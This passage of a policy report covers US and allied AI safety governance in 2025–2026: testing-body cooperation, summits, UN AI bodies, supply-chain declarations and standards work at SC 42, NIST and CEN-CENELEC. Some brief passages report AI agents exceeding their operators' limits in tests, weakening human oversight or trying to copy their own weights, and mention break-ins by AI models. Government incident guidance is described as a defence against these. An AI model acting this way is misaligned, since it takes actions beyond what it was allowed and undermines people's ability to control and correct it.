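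Britain got early access to unreleased American models through its own arrangements with developers, and the Network was never the main route to them. The Network's first two exercises used open-weight models, and its reports repeatedly said that improving methods mattered more than the scores. Losing the Network would slow progress towards comparable tests but would not by itself end British access to a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

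### What testing bodies can safely share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...*, proposes deciding what to give the whole Network by asking whether the information could include a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or cause harm. If both answers are clearly no, the institutes should share it. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with a close ally. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

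| Information | Thurnherr's proposal | What allies would lose if the US stopped sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute | Share by default | Little at first, because much is public and other members have their own tools |
| Detailed test methods, early research, risk forecasts, results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case | Expertise from US security agencies and a check on their own results |
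| Results and access before release, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the Network by default, perhaps share with close allies | Early warning of new dangers, which allies could replace only through developers |

**Standards and software** carry the least risk. Sharing them lets smaller institutes start sooner and spares developers from conflicting requests. But published American code won't keep up with new models unless someone maintains it, so the loss would grow with time. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could create a "monoculture" in which every institute has the same blind spots. The conflicting British and American cyber results for o1 support her concern, because a single shared test would have hidden the disagreement.

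**Detailed methods and later results** are harder to judge. A description of how testers got a model to write an exploit would help another institute repeat the test, but it could also help an attacker. This risk has grown since Thurnherr wrote, because models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Allies can repeat many tests once a model is public, but they can't easily replace the National Security Agency specialists who helped the Americans with o1. The pause in CAISI's public reports has made private exchanges of this kind more important, and outsiders can't see whether they continue.

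Information about unreleased models is the most valuable to share and the riskiest. It can give a government time to repair its systems before attackers get the same model. But a leak could expose a company's plans to competitors, and because access is voluntary, developers that lost trust in a testing body could stop cooperating. Thurnherr argues convincingly for keeping such information out of a ten-member network, but the case for withholding it from Britain is weaker, because Britain has handled unreleased models since at least June 2024.

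If the United States stopped sharing and Britain did the same in return, the United States would suffer too, because the British institute has far more money and its own private cyber tests. Network members also test in languages that American testers would otherwise have to cover themselves. In the first exercise, the Americans tested Llama in 14 languages but gave it worked examples only in English, and members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

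Britain could manage without many American test results as long as developers kept giving it models directly. The White House's September 2026 request was therefore a more serious threat than a refusal to share findings.

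## Summits, United Nations bodies and smaller groups of states

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but has been active in AI diplomacy. It refused to sign one summit declaration and endorsed the next, opposed a United Nations scientific panel that most US allies supported, and persuaded dozens of countries to sign its own agreements. It has objected sometimes to the content of a text and sometimes to the body in charge.

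### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Summit | What governments agreed | US position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier models together and encourage developers to test for them | Endorsed under Biden | Close to Biden's own AI order |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To link their testing bodies and work on thresholds for severe risks | Endorsed under Biden | The United States was founding the International Network |
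| Paris, February 2025 | To pursue AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Refused under Trump | None at first, though the vice president criticised the focus on safety and heavy regulation |
| Delhi, February 2026 | To share AI's benefits widely and support voluntary, industry-led security measures | Endorsed under Trump | The text left safety largely to industry |

At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Biden had issued his AI order two days before the summit opened, so the declaration added little to what his administration already planned to do.

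The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Ministers from a wider group agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without added safeguards. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

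The Paris summit opened three weeks after Trump took office. Its text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covered much more than safety. Its priorities included making AI ethical, transparent, trustworthy, and sustainable for people and the planet. Neither the United States nor Britain signed, and neither immediately explained why, according to Deccan Herald.

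Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is the best guide to the American reasons for not signing the summit statement. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology companies. Britain had nearly the opposite objection. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

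A year later the same US administration endorsed the Delhi declaration. The preamble calls for further international cooperation and for all of humanity to share AI's benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). On security, participants backed voluntary measures led by industry, technical safeguards and policies that promote innovation, Business Today (2026) reported. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. By 21 February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had signed. By 24 February the total had risen to 89 countries and two organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

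The United States also had a commercial reason to sign the host's declaration in Delhi. Its delegation announced new financing to help developing countries buy American AI, and a volunteer corps to help them use it. Refusing to sign would have undercut that offer, particularly as the declaration required nothing of its signatories.

### Objections to content and to the forum

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation in Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he made both kinds of objection.

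On content, he objected that governments focus too much on "speculative risks". He argued that this focus weakens competition, protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. He welcomed the change in the summits' theme from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

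The point about established companies has some merit, because a large company can afford safety testing more easily than a start-up can. However, government testers concentrate on frontier models, which few small companies build. The word "speculative" also fits poorly with the administration's later conduct. Four months after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber abilities, so the administration evidently took that danger seriously when it could act alone.

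Kratsios's objection to the forum was broader. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates, arguing that AI governance "must be local". He also warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed their right to decide for themselves. The objection to symbolic efforts can't have been decisive, since the United States endorsed a Delhi declaration that contained no commitments. It seems to care more about whether an international body might acquire authority over American companies. A summit ends after a few days and leaves no such body behind, whereas the United Nations has permanent staff, regular meetings and a membership that the United States cannot choose.

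### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report. An interim edition appeared for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Biden administration supported the work, and the United States was one of 30 countries represented on its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration, so the change of president came too late to affect it much.

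The United States declined to back the second edition, which came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Bengio told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but did not sign up to the final version. Britain, China and the EU all supported it.

Neither of Kratsios's objections fully explains the decision. The report concentrates on risks, but it summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, and no permanent international authority backs it. Independent experts write it, so they could finish it without American endorsement. The decision did less practical harm than if the United States had denied testers access to a model. But other governments lost a simple sign that Washington accepted the same evidence as they did, which would have made it easier to agree on what to test.

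### The UN panel and the global dialogue

| Date | UN decision or event | US position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote | Drafted and led it |
| September 2024 | Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel and a dialogue | Joined the consensus |
| August 2025 | The Assembly sets the terms for both bodies by consensus | Let the text pass without a vote |
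| September 2025 | The UN launches the dialogue in New York | Stayed away from the launch and rejected global governance |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, 117–2 | Called for a vote and voted against |

The August 2025 entry is the most surprising, because Trump had been president for seven months. American diplomats could have demanded a recorded vote on the AI resolution and opposed it. They did this at the same meeting with a text on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, casting the only vote against it. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' summary of the meeting, records no American statement on AI.

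The position hardened within weeks. In September, Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the American think tank CSIS, says the United States was alone in pushing back. Microsoft and Meta joined the launch, although the US government avoided it.

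In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP (2026). The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She called the panel and the dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

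This was mainly an objection to the forum. The panel can't regulate anything. Its members assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and publish a report every year, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for a different arrangement, but there is no record of her proposing one.

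Allies also raised concerns while supporting the panel. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement. Ukraine backed the panel but abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. Both were trying to make the panel more trustworthy, and the United States could have made similar demands while taking part.

The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether or not anyone intended harm, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) by the UN information centre UNRIC. Its report then informed the first full session of the dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told participants that 193 nations were taking part, but the session's co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary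 finally published* (2026).

Much of the discussion in Geneva concerned human rights, the protection of children and unequal access to AI. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres also called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, proposals closer to the work of the testing bodies. He argued that incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody.

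### Guterres's one-year deadline

Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others could learn from them. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

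The next day the UN Secretary-General took the proposal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that had earned public trust because governments held them to account. Inspectors in those industries can demand information or stop a product. Neither the UN panel nor the US testing body has these powers over AI.

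The American fear that UN discussions would lead towards regulation therefore has some basis. Guterres wanted shared methods in July, but by November he also wanted oversight that would cover companies, and he cited the panel and dialogue that the United States had opposed in support of it. A secretary-general can only propose such oversight, however. Governments would have to negotiate it, and any duty on an American company would need support in American law.

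Guterres's second term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push in the eleven months left before the deadline. Even a willing successor would struggle to create a working test regime without US cooperation. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, as it did the panel's membership, but its inspectors would have no right to examine an unreleased model in California.

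### Pax Silica, the Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration

The administration has been much keener on agreements about supply chains, technology security and research.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Launched December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI, and growth ahead of strict regulation |
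| Kyoto Vision | 2026 | 17 | Data, computing and integrity in scientific research |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology against misuse or unauthorised transfer |

**Pax Silica** is an American-led effort to make participating countries less dependent on vulnerable suppliers, especially China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. All except Israel also belong to the International Network. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, described it as a flexible partnership that should produce "tangible projects". One of these is a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

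Reports differ on how many governments have signed the Pax Silica declaration. Norway was the 15th, according to GovConExec. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Helberg announced nine more at a Washington summit on 25 June 2026 and gave a total of 24. The next day, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new countries on the State Department's list. That would make 25, the figure Kertai gives for August.

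Counts of Pax Silica signatories may differ because some leave out the European Union, which is not a country. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on the EU's behalf on the day of the summit. A late signature would also explain the difference. The larger figure of 35 belongs to the separate AI Opportunity Statement, so a report that gives Pax Silica 35 members has confused the two documents.

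The AI Opportunity Statement is in some tension with Kratsios's demand that AI governance be local. MLex describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, so it is an international declaration on how governments should regulate AI. The administration can reply that each country chose to sign and that no UN body will supervise it. On that view, the administration objects to international authority and cautious rules, but not to governments agreeing on AI policy.

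By early October 2026, 17 countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). It sets research priorities for access to data, computing power and research integrity. These matter to AI safety researchers as much as to other scientists, but sharing them doesn't give a testing body access to a company's model.

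**The San Francisco Declaration** followed in mid-November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This text comes closest to the concerns of testing bodies, because it is safer to send an unreleased model to an ally that protects American technology well. The declaration could therefore eventually strengthen the British case for early access.

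So far, membership of Pax Silica has not provided this protection. Britain had been a member for six months when the export-control directive of June 2026 shut out its testers. The EU signed on 25 June, while the directive still blocked its access to Mythos.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt to make safety commitments without the US government. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

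The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves most of the decision to the developer. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Their promise to share alerts about serious incidents is more useful. If the alert scheme works, governments could learn sooner about incidents like the break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in 2026.

The companies' signatures are in one respect more useful to allied governments than an American signature would be, because the companies decide whether to offer early access. But if the White House again asks the companies to delay British testing, they could comply and still argue that earlier access had not been "appropriate". The Paris Call can outlast a change of US president only if the companies keep to it and the new administration allows them to.

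### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement involved the two countries testing each other's models.

Public signs in 2026 pointed to greater distance between the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting on AI policy, made the same assessment. No official agreement on joint tests or shared incident reports appears to have followed by December. Contact continued outside the executive branch. In April, two leading Chinese AI experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders and promoted China's contributions to AI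 safety.

The absence of talks hinders Chinese government testers more than American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's open-weight models without the Chinese government's help, but Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. The US government therefore has less need of an agreement for its own testing, although downloading a model won't show it how the developer responds to a serious accident.

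### Does American absence let China shape the rules?

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the United States is making a mistake by standing aside while international norms for AI are unsettled, because a country that helps to write them can give its own companies an advantage. China put forward a new proposal on AI governance or development every year from 2023 to 2025, while cheap Chinese open-weight models have been spreading. If other countries adopt rules that suit those models, Chinese companies will find it easier to export, and American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

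China's message to developing countries is attractive. CSIS reports that at the launch of the UN dialogue, China warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In February 2026 it asked the new panel to treat help with building AI capacity as a core issue. Many governments want that help whatever they think of China. The United States also offers finance and technology, but mostly through its export programme, so the help comes with American products.

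Disagreement over norms could do real damage in testing. A Chinese state think tank has published an AI safety benchmark with a "content safety" category, which according to Wong and Fedasiuk covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. CAISI marks a model down for repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, so the same answer about Taiwan could pass one government's test and fail the other's. If UN members draw up common evaluation methods, it matters whether any of them object to such political categories. American allies can object, and Britain and the EU have both pressed for the panel's scientific independence, but their position would be stronger with US support.

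Kratsios replies that many of these efforts are symbolic, and the record of summit declarations partly supports him. The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi text without promising anything specific. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance. A UN baseline would also have little direct effect on frontier models as long as Washington opposes it and most of the models' developers are American.

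The early summits produced more than declarations. Governments used Bletchley to announce testing bodies and commission a scientific report, and Seoul to plan the International Network and collect promises from companies. The United States therefore loses little by refusing to sign a broad statement, but it can lose influence over methods by staying out of the technical work that follows. For that reason, its refusal to sign in Paris mattered less than its vote against the UN panel. The United States has limited its loss of influence by staying in the International Network, which China does not belong to.

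A later president could quickly reverse US policy at the UN by supporting the panel's next group of experts, since the first group's term ends on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next presidential inauguration. By then the panel should have published at least two more annual reports, and other governments may have settled on testing methods that American officials did not help write.

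## Technical standards for AI safety

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, casts the United States' vote in the main international committee on AI standards. A new president can't replace ANSI or the company experts who advise it, so American policy there changes more slowly than in a government testing programme. The administration has much more control over the guidance that NIST writes itself, which other countries also use.

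A technical standard is a written method that experts have agreed on for tasks such as defining terms, managing risks or reporting test results. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### How the international committee makes a standard

The committee is called SC 42. It belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards organisations. A standard normally goes through five steps:

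1. A national member or another eligible body proposes a project. The committee's members vote on whether to take it on, and several must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a first draft.
3. The members comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it until no important group still has a sustained objection.
4. National members vote on a draft international standard over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
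5. If the draft has changed technically since that vote, members vote again on a final text before ISO and IEC publish it.

Developing a standard usually takes about three years, so a project can easily begin under one US president and end under another. SC 42 dates from 2017, according to ISO, and its standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, appeared in 2022.

Each country has one vote in SC 42, but Americans hold several useful positions. ANSI provides the committee's secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027. An American also leads the working group on data, while experts from Japan and South Korea hold other posts, according to a list from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. ISO and IEC rules require the chair and secretariat to act for the whole committee, not their own countries.

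### Who speaks for the United States

An American industry committee called INCITS runs the advisory group that works out the US position before ANSI votes. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists members including IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, John Deere, Lockheed Martin and Nokia's American business. The group's officers came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller company, CertientAI, according to INCITS's *AI*. NIST also takes part, but its experts have to persuade the companies.

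This arrangement protects against a sudden US exit. Trump could withdraw the country from the World Health Organization because the US government was the member, but the US member of ISO is ANSI. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) still listed the United States as a participating member of SC 42's parent committee. The companies also have a reason to attend under any president, since a standard that suits their products makes exporting easier.

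Slow change can also be a disadvantage for safety. Universities and consumer groups often can't afford to send experts to meetings for years, as large companies can. AI also changes so much in three years that a detailed test of a frontier model could be out of date before members had voted on it. International standards are therefore better suited to vocabulary, record-keeping and management than to the dangerous-capability tests that governments run before a model's release.

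### Where an administration does have influence

NIST coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards. Circular A-119, a budget office policy, directs agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical and to help write them. A 1995 statute supports that policy, but the group that coordinates it for AI is much easier to change. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* requires the group to meet at least three times a year. The charter expires after three years unless renewed, and the parent committee can dissolve the group at any time.

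The government also influences standards by paying people to write them. Since March 2025, NIST has run a project to produce "zero drafts", thorough early texts that it can propose to a standards body. NIST chooses a topic with public input, publishes a concept paper, revises one or more drafts and submits the result. The standards body can change the text or decline to use it.

NIST's first two topics were public documentation for models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. It released a draft on the first in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The second was still an outline that summer. The outline gives a general framework for planning tests and deliberately leaves out specific methods, so a government could not learn from it how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

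If an administration cut NIST's staff, ANSI would keep its vote, but the United States would bring fewer finished proposals. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called NIST's international influence "unmatched" in a statement collected in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office. He also complained that NIST lacked resources. His group's members benefit from NIST's work, but the group's support shows that some of the industry wants a stronger NIST.

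The Trump administration wants to keep this influence. CAISSI's tasks include working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Because each country has one vote, the United States can pursue that aim only by offering drafts that other members want to adopt. ANSI (2026) highlighted NIST's consulting role under Executive Order 14409, but a classified test can't serve this aim, because an international committee can't vote on a method that its members may not read.

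### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known AI guidance is its AI Risk Management Framework, which it published on 26 January 2023. Congress asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST held three workshops and took comments on two drafts before finishing it. The framework is voluntary and divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions:

- "govern" covers policies and responsibilities
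- "map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and what could go wrong there
- "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks
- "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and how.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI risk management framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration argued that government guidance shouldn't push AI developers towards particular political views. Well over a year later, NIST has not published the revised text. In a notice on *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST says only that a revision is in progress, and the original is still available for download from the main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

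The deletions would affect work on fairness most. Version 1.0 recommends that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that handle AI risk, and NIST would almost certainly delete that passage. The framework also lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The instruction doesn't mention fairness, so NIST could keep or remove this item.

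The three deletions would change very little in tests of cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Delay is a bigger problem, because NIST wrote the framework before companies were using AI agents that could work alone for hours. NIST has added some material since, including a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it published a concept note for another supplement, on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, so the administration has evidently not dropped the older vocabulary everywhere.

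### What a revision would change in Singapore

An American edit to the NIST framework could affect users abroad, such as those in Singapore. Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework in which companies answer questions about their procedures and run technical tests on their own AI systems. In October 2023, Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of AI Verify to parts of the NIST framework. A company that has completed the AI Verify checks can use the table to show an American customer which NIST recommendations it has covered.

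If NIST deleted its recommendation that organisations assess the environmental effects of training and running a model, a company completing Singapore's AI Verify process would still have to answer questions under its principle on the well-being of society and the environment. An updated crosswalk between the two frameworks would show no American match for that principle. The old crosswalk would remain accurate because it refers to version 1.0 of the NIST framework.

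Once American customers asked for the new version of NIST's framework, each company would have to work out the differences itself until NIST and Singapore prepared another crosswalk. Checking a few deleted lines would take an afternoon. But if NIST reorganised the four functions or renumbered its recommendations, companies would have to redo much of their paperwork, even if the advice stayed the same.

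Other international references to the framework are looser and would take less work to update. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes the framework in its catalogue of AI policies as voluntary and non-binding. A national contact point added that entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), in May 2026, while the framework was being revised, and an editor could update it in minutes.

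International standards also influence American ones. NIST adapted the definition of an AI system in its AI Risk Management Framework from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989. Replacing it with a purely American definition would make the framework less useful abroad.

### CAISI's guidelines for tests and agents

The US testing body has written new guidance faster than NIST has revised the framework. The table shows the status in early December 2026.

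| Document | Change since January 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | White House ordered deletions in July 2025 | Version 1.0 still stands |
| Guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models | None since the US AI Safety Institute's second draft, in January 2025 | Draft |
| Practices for automated benchmark evaluations | New in early 2026 | Draft |
| Reports on test statistics and on monitoring AI after release | New in 2026 | Published |
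| Classification of attacks on machine-learning systems | New vocabulary and a focus on agents | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| Practices for incidents involving AI agents | New in October 2026 | Published |
| Practices for evaluating uplift | New in November 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

The International Network's practices for automated tests drew on CAISI's benchmark draft, and other governments can keep them even if CAISI never finishes the draft. The misuse guidelines, by contrast, seem to have stalled. An administration can leave a draft it dislikes unfinished, without having to revoke it or explain why.

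One of the new reports, NIST AI 800-3, argues that testers should state the statistical model behind their results. For example, a score on 40 problems might describe only those problems, or it might estimate how an AI model would do on thousands of similar ones. The estimate has a wider margin of error. Governments that don't say which they mean can get identical scores and still disagree about whether one AI model is better than another.

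CAISI also began a standards initiative for AI agents in early 2026, aiming for agents that act securely for their users and work with one another. In October, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is CAISI's most detailed guidance on agents.

The three agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. They exclude cases where an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions. They also define a near miss, which matters because companies often learn more from near misses than from the few cases that cause harm.

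The agencies' ten practices are voluntary and mostly concrete. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and restrict any channel it could use to copy its own weights. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, so two companies could still classify the same incident differently.

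This guidance goes further than CAISI's 2025 instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" might suggest. By October 2026, agents had exceeded their limits in real tests, and the same administration was publishing advice on how to stop them.

Voluntary guidance can also carry more weight when the government is the customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies choose AI products. A later administration could use federal purchasing to require different tests without waiting for an international vote.

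### "Super intelligence" in technical documents

NIST quickly applied Trump's September 2026 order on terminology and renamed the federal working group on AI standards. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released the draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems as a "Super Intelligence" report with a new series number. The classification is meant to give testers and developers a common language.

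Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended in late November. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term.

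The change from "AI" to "SI" (superintelligence) in federal documents creates extra work for standards bodies, even though it doesn't alter any tests and readers can substitute one term for the other. Developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, while the federal documents now also use it for ordinary chatbots. SC 42 still uses "artificial intelligence" in its title and its main terminology standard. NIST will probably have to put its proposals back into SC 42's terms before other countries consider them, and if a later president reversed the change, NIST would have to edit everything again.

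### Europe's standards under the AI Act

European standards for AI have a legal mandate that NIST's guidance lacks. The European Commission formally asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. Their joint AI committee adopts some international standards and writes other standards itself. The Commission then checks whether each standard matches the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. If a standard matches, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

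That reference gives companies a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its method meets those requirements. This gives American exporters a strong reason to follow the European text, even if NIST's guidance differs.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. It sets requirements for how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It appears to be the only one to have gained legal effect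 by early December. When CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to follow.

The programme is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their objection is reasonable, because companies are more likely to trust a standard if their experts could dispute it. But companies also can't use a standard to prepare for a legal deadline until it is available.

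EU legislators dealt with part of the problem by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A legal mandate therefore protected the European programme from a change of US president, but it didn't prevent committees from working slowly or EU legislators from changing the timetable.

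Europe's process also depends heavily on private experts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent. Her request followed a complaint, and the complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on their AI committee. Outsiders could ask similar questions about the American advisory group, but the answers would matter less because no US law gives the group's standards the same effect.

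The European standards cover how companies build and manage high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the standards wouldn't replace American tests of frontier models. A hiring tool could meet every requirement of EN 18286 without anyone having tested whether its underlying model could help a user break into a power company's network.

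## How allied governments prepare for US shifts

Allied governments have five main ways to protect their AI safety work from changes in Washington, and most use several at once.

| Strategy | Documented case | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Washington engaged by changing emphasis | Britain renames its institute and signs a technology deal | Less work on some harms, and pressure on taxes and online safety rules | Washington can tie the deal to unrelated disputes |
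| Build testing capacity at home | Britain adds £120 million for its institute | Public money and scarce experts | Testers still need models |
| Agree access directly with companies | British agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Dependence on the companies under test | Companies can refuse, and US export law can stop them |
| Give regulators legal powers | The EU's AI Act | Work for developers and the threat of US tariffs | No hold over a model that nobody offers in Europe |
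| Cooperate without the United States | British agreements with Canada and Norway | Officials' time | The partners control few frontier models |

### Changing emphasis to keep Washington engaged

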